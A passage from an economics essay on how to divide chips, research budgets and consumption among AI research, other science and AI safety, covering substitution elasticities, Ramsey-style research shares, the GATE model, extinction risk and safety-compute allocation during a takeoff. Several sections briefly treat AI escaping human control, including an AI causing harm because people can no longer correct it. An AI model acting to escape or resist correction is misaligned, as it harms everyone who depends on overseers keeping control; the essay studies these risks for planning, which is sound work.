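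The two estimates imply very different ways of dividing a laboratory's chips. Suppose a laboratory uses half of its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, and its AI researchers then become a hundred times as efficient. Under Benjamin Jones's spending rule, a σ of 2.58 means that about 99.9 percent of the chips should run AI researchers. If σ is zero, only 1 percent should, and the rest should go to experiments. The laboratory doesn't have to commit to either split, because it can use many of its chips for both purposes. It can move some of them each month and see whether research speeds up.

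### Weak links across the economy

Even if AI research accelerates, other fields and industries may not be able to use the results quickly. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Every task in its model is essential, so Jones and Tonetti call the slowest tasks weak links. Their main value for σ is 0.3, lower than the 0.5 that Benjamin Jones uses for research.

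They start with an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Cognitive work is, by one estimate, about a third of the economy. If AI became infinitely productive at all of it, output would rise by about 18 percent with σ at 0.3, or 50 percent with σ at 0.5.

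These figures leave out the benefit of reallocation, which Benjamin Jones includes. If the people and equipment that used to do cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as existing workers, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent instead of 18. Retraining everyone would take years, and many people would be less productive in their new jobs, so the true gain is probably between the two.

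Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of US business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 6 percent by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

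So the model can produce an explosion, but it takes decades, compared with six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. Charles Jones likewise argues in his own paper that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

A low σ explains only part of the difference. In Tadepalli's calculation, setting σ at 0.3 would lower capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.9, still well above 1. The speed at which AI takes over people's tasks matters more. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the share of tasks that people do shrinks at first by 1.7 percent a year in the business version and 4 percent in the computer version. Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone shrinks the human-only share of AI research by about 69 percent a year.

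Both could be right about the work they describe. METR's tests consist of software and research tasks, while Jones and Tonetti model an economy that includes rewiring buildings and caring for patients with dementia. Their model also uses a single automation process for research and everything else, so AI research can't be automated faster than the rest of the economy. That makes the model better evidence about how long society will wait for the benefits than about whether AI research will accelerate.

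Their historical estimates are uncertain too. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that across US business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum gap falls to 0.1 percentage points.

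If weak links are the main constraint, the planner shouldn't cut other fields in the hope that AI will soon make up the lost work. Most research money should stay where it is, and AI research should concentrate on tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti's history supports this focus on automating new tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth.

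### Is broad automation worth more than automated research?

The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy than by automating research. There are good reasons to think so. Research is only about 3 percent of the economy, so there is far more work to automate elsewhere. Economies can also grow without new discoveries, by adding workers, machines and buildings. And research involves so many different skills that an AI system able to do all of a scientist's job could probably do many other jobs too. AI may therefore change much of the economy before it fully automates research.

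However, the planner has to decide where the next chip should go, and the use with the largest total value isn't always the best place for it. Suppose AI supplies extra workers and equipment, which the planner can put into either production or research. In production, they raise output in proportion. In research, each doubling of effort adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, the strength that Liu and Ma assume:

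| Extra workers and equipment, as a share of the economy | Immediate gain in production | Gain in annual growth if used in research | Time for research to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.7 points | 4 years |
| 30% | 30% | 2.4 points | 11 years |
| 100% | 100% | 3.6 points | 19 years |

The first AI workers add a lot to research because there are so few researchers now that adding AI workers equal to 3 percent of the economy doubles their number. Later AI workers add much less to research but almost as much as before to production. So the planner could be right to put research first even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. The table assumes that growth stays higher for as long as the extra research continues. If ideas get harder to find, research will take longer to catch up with production, and more of the AI workers should go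 to production.

A better reason to doubt that AI research should come first is that it may not improve the abilities other fields need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, and broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving its algorithms, so it could become extraordinarily good at making training code run faster, and improve at an accelerating rate, while remaining mediocre at nursing or construction. They think an acceleration might be concentrated in work that is easy to check, such as coding and parts of mathematics, although progress there could eventually spread to harder work.

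The acceleration might also be temporary, even within AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, efficiency could then at most double. Some improvements also have natural limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts for reasons like these.

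A planner who agreed with Erdil and Barnett would use more chips to run existing models for businesses and the public, and fewer to develop new ones. The remaining AI research would aim at abilities that many industries need, such as handling objects, working reliably for weeks and learning a new job from a few examples. This would probably slow the software loop, because engineers would have less time to improve training code. It would also give medicine, construction and other slow fields more of the help they need, which would make any later acceleration in AI research more useful to them.

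## How much present consumption should be given up for research?

Research takes about 3 percent of the economy. A planner who followed the standard economic model of saving would spend several times as much on it, even without any speedup from AI. Frank Ramsey introduced the model in 1928 to work out how much of its income a nation should save. He had ordinary investment in mind, but the same reasoning applies to research, which also reduces consumption now and increases it later.

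### The best research share

Ramsey's planner adds up welfare over all future years:

welfare = sum over years t of e^(−ρt) × u(consumption per person in year t)

The first factor applies the discount rate, ρ. The function u is the value people get from consumption, c. It equals ln(c) if the curvature, η, is 1 and c^(1−η)/(1−η) otherwise.

Suppose output per worker equals the level of technology, A, and society spends a share s of it on research. Each worker then consumes (1 − s)A. To find the best share, imagine that society spends 1 percent more on research for one year. Consumption that year falls by s/(1 − s) percent. Research speeds up by λ percent, so if technology normally grows at rate g, it ends the year λg percent ahead of where it would have been.

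This lead raises consumption in every later year, but its value to the planner shrinks over time. Part of it disappears at a rate of βg a year, because research gets harder as technology advances. The planner also discounts it by ρ for the delay, and by a further (η − 1)g because later people are richer. (An extra dollar loses value at a rate of ηg, but 1 percent of a growing income is worth more dollars each year, which offsets g of that.) Over all later years, the lead is worth λg / (ρ + (η − 1 + β)g). The planner should raise s until the cost equals this gain:

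s / (1 − s) = λg / (ρ + (η − 1 + β)g)

If utility is logarithmic (η = 1) and the planner is very patient (ρ close to zero), g cancels out and the right-hand side becomes λ/β, which is r. The best share is then r/(1 + r). The estimate of r for the whole economy is one third, which gives a best share of 25 percent.

The table sets λ at 1 and ρ at 2 percent, so an r of one third means a β of 3:

| r | β | η | Best share if g = 2% | Best share if g = 20% |
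|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 48% |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% | 32% |

In the first row, making progress ten times as fast raises the best share by only 4 percentage points, while raising r from one third to 1, with growth still at 2 percent, raises it by 13. Faster progress makes a year of research more productive, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner and makes later people richer, so they need the help less. Raising η from 1 to 2 is enough to cancel the effect of a tenfold acceleration. A planner setting a research budget should therefore care at least as much about whether AI changes the returns to research as about how fast it makes the economy grow.

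Speed matters more when the growth rate g is low compared with ρ. If g fell from 2 to 0.5 percent, the best share in the first row would fall from 20 to about 12 percent.

The best share also depends on the individual values of λ and β, even when their ratio r stays the same. If λ is 0.4 and β is 1.2, r is still one third, but the best share at 2 percent growth falls from 20 to 15 percent, because more of any extra effort duplicates other work. The formula also attributes all technological progress to research. If half of that progress would happen anyway, for example through practice on the job, the best share falls from 20 to 11 percent.

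### Where the formula stops applying

The formula assumes steady growth, which requires research effort to keep growing at βg/λ a year. In the first row of the table, that rate is 6 percent when g is 2 percent and 60 percent when g is 20 percent. The number of human researchers could never grow by 60 percent a year, though the number of AI researchers might for a while.

It also assumes that the growth of this effort comes from outside the model, so it leaves out the economic loop, in which extra output pays for more research. Trammell and Korinek describe when this loop becomes explosive. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when society has 1 percent more machines, and let ξ be the same for the pace of research. Growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that the equations reach infinity at a finite date, if:

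ξ / (1 − α) > β

Today α is about a third, so with β at 3, ξ would have to be above 2, which is impossible if λ is at most 1. But if machines came to do most production and α rose to 0.9, a ξ of just over 0.3 would be enough. The steady-growth formula is therefore reasonable while people still do most of the work, but becomes unreliable once machines can replace them in both research and production.

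### Do measured returns to research support a larger share?

Economists have also estimated what research returns to society as a whole, including the benefits that inventors can't charge for. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine a country that stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but from then on it is always a year behind. So:

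benefit per dollar = (growth rate / interest rate) / research share of output

US income per person grows by about 1.8 percent a year, and research costs about 2.7 percent of output. At an interest rate of 5 percent, each dollar spent on research yields about $13 in benefits. Costs and benefits would be equal at an interest rate of 67 percent a year.

Some of this growth surely comes from other spending, such as buying the machines that contain the new technology. Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020) describes a version that raises the cost from 2.7 to 6.7 percent of output, which reduces the benefit to $5.30 and the annual return to 27 percent. Other corrections raise the estimates, since foreigners also use American discoveries and output statistics miss much of the value of better health.

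These are average returns, but the planner needs to know the return on the next dollar. In the Ramsey model, that return is lower because some of the extra work is duplication and the lead it creates fades. With λ at 0.4 and β at 1.2, it is about $3.70 rather than $13. That would still be an excellent investment, but it makes the case for a crash programme much weaker than a $13 return would.

*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) examines studies that compare productivity growth across industries with different research budgets. They estimate an average return of about 28 percent a year when they count only an industry's own research, and nearly 100 percent when they add the benefits from other industries' research. The studies ignore duplicated effort and the effect of today's discoveries on later research, but the paper shows that their estimates are still lower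 bounds on the true return.

Jones and Williams then calculate how much more research would be worthwhile. In their model, the return to research falls roughly in inverse proportion to the share of output spent on it. If research returns 30 percent and ordinary capital returns 7 percent, society should increase research a little more than fourfold, which would lower its return to 7 percent. The published version (Jones and Williams 1998) gives the best level of research spending as "at least two to four times" the actual level.

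Two to four times the US share would be roughly 5 to 11 percent of output. The Ramsey formula gives more than that mainly because a planner with a ρ of 2 percent accepts a lower return. With ρ at 5 percent and η at 1, the planner requires a return of 7 percent, as Jones and Williams do. The formula then gives a share of about 10 percent for a λ of 0.4 and a β of 1.2. The two methods rely on different data, so their rough agreement is some evidence that society spends too little on research. But neither is an experiment, and research may look more productive than it is because industries with better opportunities do more of it.

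### Dividing compute between science and production

If AI can do all kinds of work, the planner has to decide how much compute should do research and how much should produce things people want now. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can perform every task at some cost in compute and the stock of compute grows at a constant rate, g_Q. In the long run, the share of compute that should go to science is:

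g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)ηg_Q)

(Restrepo writes γ for η.) With logarithmic utility and a very patient planner, this becomes 1/(1 + β). Because Restrepo's λ is 1, that is again r/(1 + r).

Suppose compute grows by 30 percent a year, β is 3 and ρ is 2 percent. Science should then get 24 percent of compute if η is 1, but only 12 percent if η is 2. Faster growth again matters little, since these shares would barely change even if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing capacity does.

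The curvature of utility matters more here than in the earlier table because people get richer even without new discoveries. In this example, technology grows by 10 percent a year and compute by 30 percent, so output grows by 40 percent.

These shares apply in the long run. Restrepo finds that science should get more than its long-run share at first if it starts out behind what the available compute could support. Growth never explodes in this model, because compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. The model therefore doesn't cover a planner who could use the extra output to build chips faster.

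### GATE: how much should society invest in AI?

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, lets the planner build those chips. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings.

The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. Training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and the resulting model can be copied freely. Running AI supplies "digital workers", each of which uses compute for as long as it works. More running compute can partly make up for less training, because an AI system can reason for longer or try a problem many times. In GATE's default settings, a hundredfold increase in running compute extends a model's abilities as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution has a limit, so AI can't do some tasks until the planner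 trains a larger model.

Neither use is enough by itself, because GATE treats tasks as complements, with a σ of about 0.6.

By default, full automation in GATE takes about 60 billion times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better software) as the largest training run at the start. The planner's progress is limited because expanding chip production quickly is very expensive and about 30 percent of chips wear out each year. Returns to research are also modest, because a 1 percent rise in spending is assumed to buy only about 0.35 percent more research labour. Per doubling of cumulative spending, r is about 1.8 for chips and 0.4 for software.

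The planner still invests enormous sums. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. This is about 80 times the world spending on chips and on hardware and software research assumed in GATE. The planner invests so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year and fully capable AI could do much of their work, so getting it even a year sooner is worth a great deal.

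Potlogea and Ho test how far the result depends on GATE's optimistic assumptions:

| Version of GATE | Best AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Default | 24% of world output |
| Investors capture only a small part of the benefits of research | Barely changes |
| The same, plus a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks | About 15% |

The default version also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. With the two changes in the table and a third that stops workers from moving to new tasks, growth is slower but still reaches 12 percent once AI can do 40 percent of tasks. An earlier announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), calls its default investment of 20 percent of output unrealistic, partly because GATE lets AI replace people at every task without needing robots or other equipment.

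The 24 percent includes the cost of building chips and data centres, so it is not comparable with the research shares above. Consumption would not have to fall by 24 percent of output, because the world already saves about 27 percent and GATE's planner takes some of the money for AI from ordinary investment. Diverting all ordinary investment to AI would let roads, houses and factories fall into disrepair, so consumption would eventually fall too.

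GATE's planner may be too impatient. The default ρ is 5 percent, which the paper bases on the rates that governments use to discount future consumption. Those rates usually already allow for people getting richer, which GATE counts again through η. With growth at 2 percent and η at GATE's default of 1.45, a consumption discount rate of 5 percent implies a ρ of only about 2 percent. A lower ρ would make the planner invest even more.

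Other omissions point the other way. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub notes that AI research can also do harm, for example by making weapons harder to control. Companies don't pay for this harm, just as they don't collect all the benefits, so Golub doubts it is obvious that society does too little AI research. Golub also objects that GATE keeps σ fixed, although AI that starts out helping experienced workers may later replace them.

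GATE's largest gap for a planner choosing among sciences is that it leaves out progress in every technology except AI, so it can't show whether the next billion dollars would do more good in AI or in vaccine research. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI recommends using it for general patterns rather than exact numbers, and warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan. The general pattern is that if full automation is possible, large investments are worth making long before they pay off, but GATE is weak evidence for giving up any particular percentage of consumption.

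### How patient should the planner be?

Economists have argued about ρ and η for decades, most recently over climate change, where people also have to pay now for benefits that come much later. Ramsey thought it was wrong to give future people's welfare less weight just for living later. Nicholas Stern took a similar view in his 2006 review for the British government. He set ρ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. William Nordhaus replied that such a patient planner would save far more than people actually do. He used a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which fit market interest rates better.

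With λ at 1 and β at 3, their values give these research shares:

| Source of values | ρ | η | Best share if g = 2% | Best share if g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 17% | 20% |
| GATE's defaults | 5% | 1.45 | 14% | 21% |

All three would spend much more on research than any country does now. Faster growth also reduces the differences between them, because ρ matters less when the benefits arrive sooner. So people who disagree about the ethics of discounting can still agree that research should get more money.

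A common objection to a very low ρ is that it demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now. This objection is weaker for research than for other kinds of saving because ideas get harder to find, which limits how much sacrifice is worthwhile. In the steady-growth model, as long as η is at least 1, the best research share can't exceed r/(1 + r), however patient the planner is.

Nordhaus's appeal to how people actually save has a weakness, because people who save too little mostly harm themselves, while a planner who neglects research harms others who had no say in the decision. But a government that is much more patient than its voters may be voted out before it finishes its programme.

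Evidence on η is also mostly about individual choices. GATE cites a review of 2,735 estimates of how readily people shift spending from one year to another, and the US average implies an η of about 1.7. Another review it cites finds values around 1 in most economic studies and much higher values in studies of financial markets. The planner's η also reflects how much inequality between generations matters, which can't be determined by studying household savings.

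The choice of η matters more when growth is faster, because the required return is ρ + ηg. With ρ at 5 percent and growth at GATE's default of 23 percent, the required return is 28 percent a year if η is 1 and 143 percent if η is 6, the highest value GATE allows.

### What if growth is explosive?

With explosive growth, the sum of discounted welfare may not have a finite value. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, the sum is finite only if ρ is greater than (1 − η)g. Any positive ρ is enough when η is 1 or more. But if η is 0.5 and g is 40 percent, ρ would have to be above 20 percent.

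Hyperbolic growth is worse, because consumption becomes infinite at a finite date. If η is 1 or less, every plan that reaches infinite consumption has infinite value, so the planner can't use the sum to choose between reaching it in ten years and reaching it in ten thousand. This is one reason GATE leaves out progress in other technologies, which could make growth hyperbolic.

When η is above 1, the value of consumption has a ceiling. If η is 2, raising consumption from its present level to infinity is worth only twice as much as doubling it. A year of unlimited consumption would then only just make up for a year in which everyone consumed half as much as now.

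Suppose that consumption will stay at today's level for 21 years and then rise enormously. By giving up a fixed share of consumption from now on, people could make this happen after 20 years instead. Without discounting, the most they should give up is:

| η | If consumption then rises a thousandfold | If consumption then becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | Any share short of everything |
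| 1.1 | 22% | 39% |
| 1.45 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |

Nobody will ever have infinite consumption, so the middle column is more useful. Its values still range from 5 to 29 percent for the values of η that economists commonly use. For a planner who expects explosive growth, η is therefore one of the most important numbers, and we can't learn its value from better forecasts of AI progress.

A high η means people should give up less consumption for a growth explosion, but it may not prevent one. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which robots build more robots and keep getting better at it. The return on investment then rises so fast that, for any constant η, people save enough to keep growth accelerating. The acceleration would stop only if η rose quickly enough as people got richer.

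### Who gives up the consumption?

A model with one representative household can't show who loses. Suppose a country raises research from 3 to 15 percent of output all at once, with λ at 0.4, β at 1.2 and normal growth at 2 percent. Consumption falls by 12 percent at first, catches up with its old path after about nine years, and is eventually 50 percent higher than it would have been.

People who die in the first nine years would only lose. With logarithmic utility and no discounting, a person would have to live about 19 more years for the later gains to outweigh the early losses. Most young people would gain overall, but many pensioners wouldn't. Real delays would be longer, because new discoveries take time to spread.

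If normal growth were 20 percent instead of 2 percent, every stage would be ten times as fast. Consumption would catch up within a year, and people would recover their losses in about two years. Rapid progress would therefore remove most of the conflict between old and young, if research paid off that quickly.

How much consumption should be given up for research depends on whose consumption it is. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimates in what it calls a highly stylised calculation that a dollar of research funding does 45 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year would do more than twice as much good as a dollar of research funding. By this estimate, research is worth funding by taxing well-off people, but not by cutting aid to the very poor.

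This choice also depends on η, the curvature of utility. If η is 1, a 10 percent cut in consumption harms someone on $500 a year as much as someone on $50,000. If η is 2, it harms the poorer person a hundred times as much. Economists usually treat a high η as a reason to do less research, because future people will be richer, but it is a stronger reason to make today's rich pay for whatever research society does.

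People who give up consumption to speed up AI research may also get little of the later gains. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn more than they did before AI could do their jobs, but their wages stop growing with the economy, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute. The planner in these models doesn't face this problem because the models assume that everyone shares in the growth. A real government would have to arrange that, through taxes or by giving citizens a stake in the computing infrastructure they helped pay for.

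## How does the risk of catastrophe change the allocation?

So far the planner has weighed faster progress only against the resources it requires. But advanced AI could also cause a catastrophe, for example if people permanently lost control of it or someone used it to design a deadly virus. The planner therefore also has to decide how much risk to accept for faster progress, and how much money and compute to devote to reducing that risk.

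We can include extinction in Ramsey's welfare sum by multiplying each year's discounted welfare by the chance that humanity survives that long. A constant extinction risk of 1 percent a year has the same effect as adding 1 percentage point to the discount rate, ρ. A one-time 10 percent chance of immediate extinction reduces expected future welfare by 10 percent.

The planner must now put a value on being alive, which earlier models could ignore because everyone survived in every plan. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. Spread over 40 remaining years, this makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times yearly consumption per person.

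### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Suppose consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without advanced AI, and the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half of which reflects ordinary deaths. AI would raise growth at once but might immediately kill everyone. With a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption, the largest risk worth taking is:

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 30% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves other deaths |
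|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 72% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 18% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

When the curvature of utility, η, is 1, fast enough growth can make up for almost any risk. When η is 2, the planner accepts much less risk, because even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about 22 percent more valuable than it is today. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that gain anyway, while extinction would eliminate all the value of future life.

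In slides summarising his 2024 paper on this choice, Charles Jones (2025) reports that a planner with an η of 1 would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. With an η of 2 or 3, the limit falls to 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease, the planner would accept a risk of about 25 percent even with an η of 3.

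Longer lives make such a difference because, unlike extra goods, they don't lose value as people get richer. A planner with a high η should therefore care much more about what AI does for medicine than about how much it raises output. If some AI systems can speed up medical research without adding much danger, they should get chips before more powerful general systems do.

The mortality argument is strongest for a planner who counts only people alive now, because for them a death from cancer and a death from AI are equally bad. But extinction also prevents all later generations from existing, and curing cancer does not make up for that. A planner who values those generations would accept less risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives.

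In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion. They compare 1.75 percent growth under human control with 30 percent growth after AI takes over society's main decisions. With ρ at 3 percent, their planner would accept a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction if η is 1, but only 0.28 percent if η is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent if η is 2.

Most of the difference from the table above comes from how they value life. Their numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as someone whose life is barely worth living. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, roughly a hundred times what US agencies assume. With the agencies' value, the acceptable risk would be about 20 percent instead of 0.28 percent. The planner becomes more cautious as η rises, but these results are only weak evidence that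 the acceptable risk is close to zero.

Growiec and Prettner also consider later catastrophes, which Jones leaves out. An AI system might pursue good goals at first and then cause harm as circumstances change, because people could no longer correct it. If the danger kept rising as the economy grew, their planner would never choose AI at an η of 1.5, no matter how fast it grew.

### How much should society spend on safety?

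If society is going to develop AI anyway, the planner still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. In the 2025 paper, Jones derives a rule for the share of income, s, that should go to reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the rule gives spending of about 1.8 percent of GDP.

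Jones then assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In the March 2025 draft, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year if the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 0.5 percent. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

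These figures seem too high, even at the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. In the model, this would lower each person's risk of death by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten.

After correcting for this, the same budgets make sense for risks ten times as large, so spending 8.3 percent of GDP fits a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent fits a 10 percent risk. The case for large spending therefore depends on taking the higher risk estimates seriously, as many AI researchers do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

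For a 1 percent risk, the optimal spending in the corrected model is zero, unless the first dollars are at least 2.4 times as effective as Jones assumes. They may well be, because society spends so little on AI safety now that researchers probably haven't tried many of the cheapest ideas. Jones also leaves out future generations, and including them would justify spending more.

Growiec and Prettner instead calculate the most a planner would pay to eliminate the risk. With η at 1 and growth at 30 percent, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. An economy growing that fast would make up the cut in about seven years, so the loss is less extreme than it sounds. The figure can't be read as a budget, because nobody knows how to buy certain safety at any price.

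### Who should give up compute for safety research?

Safety researchers also need compute to test models, study how they work and train them to behave as intended. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether an AI company should take this compute from its customers or from capability research.

Gan models a takeoff, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan assumes this split as a starting point and does not recommend it.

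The company's compute doubles every six months, and λ is again one half, so halving capability research's share would delay the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months.

The risk of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control, has two parts. State risk builds up for every month a model of a given ability is in use. Step risk comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

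monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

In Gan's main scenario, half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety compute, so doubling that compute speeds up safety learning by about a fifth.

A regulator then minimises the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no advance can arrive more than 12 months late.

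Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous advance, so each unit reduces risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends.

How much that second delay matters depends on whether customers could use the extra compute. Chips designed for training models, for example, might be poorly suited to serving people. Gan compares the two sources when customers are already paying for safety research at a constant 14.8 percent of compute:

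| Share of compute customers receive after the takeoff | Risk reduction per unit of lost services, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Customers should therefore pay if they can use more than 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff, and capability research should pay too if they can't. This threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

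| Change to the scenario | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| λ is 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 98% |
| λ is 1 | 41% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 240% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
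| The limit on lost services is three times as high | 107% |
| The takeoff lasts 9 or 36 months | 61% |
| The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75% | 63.5% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that capability research should give up as much compute as customers can use. This happens when slowing research causes little delay, or when customers would badly miss the services they lose. A higher limit on lost services also raises the threshold, because customers then have less compute left and each further cut hurts them more.

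The last row is useful to a planner because people who disagree widely about the size of the risk can still agree on where the compute should come from. A higher or lower overall risk changes the value of both options equally. People would have to settle other questions first, though. In Gan's main scenario, the compute should come from capability research once that research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, a level some companies may already have passed.

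### Why safety research should come early

With the same limit on lost services, the regulator can reduce the risk further by moving safety research towards the start of the takeoff:

| Policy, paid for by customers | Safety research's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Chance of catastrophe, low-risk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
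| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% | 14% |
| Up to eleven changes | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51% | 14% |

Safety knowledge is more useful the earlier it is gained, because more danger remains for it to reduce. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted to safety research at the start, when models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. Changing the share of compute once brings nearly all the benefit, so the regulator doesn't need a complicated schedule. Allowing cuts to capability research as well would lower the high-risk figure by less than one percentage point.

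The case for starting safety research early would weaken if that research became much more productive as AI improved. In Gan's model, it would have to become more than three times as productive during the takeoff before the best plan could shift safety compute towards the end, relative to customers' compute.

All these probabilities come from a scenario built on people's judgements of the risk, so they aren't forecasts or measurements. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The productivity of safety research is estimated from another judgement, that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause would reduce it to 30 percent, the best policy in the table would leave a risk of 43 percent instead of 51. If the pause would reduce it only to 50 percent, the remaining risk would be 58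 percent.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. In a version of the model where the danger continues afterwards, the best constant split leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Whether the danger ends may therefore matter far more than how the company divides its chips.

### When safety research becomes the bottleneck

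More capability research won't bring useful AI sooner if the resulting models are too dangerous to use. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), considers a regulator who limits the risk of catastrophe to about 1 percent a month. Without further safety knowledge, the strongest model in its scenario would exceed this limit 57-fold.

Safety researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all the company's compute, so they need at least 17 months. The company also has to develop the model, and it has at most 30 months in total if it can delay for a year before a rival catches up. It can reduce the risk enough in that time only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

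Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project's judgements imply one value, but the true value could be much lower, in which case the regulator would have to accept either more danger or more delay. Experiments that measure how much different kinds of safety work reduce risk are therefore worth funding early. Gan finds that better evidence also lowers the cost to customers, because the regulator no longer has to plan for the worst case.

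### Could faster progress be safer?

Slowing down reduces risk only if waiting is reasonably safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it often isn't, because dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist. If each year with them carries some chance of catastrophe, a society that stops advancing will eventually suffer one.

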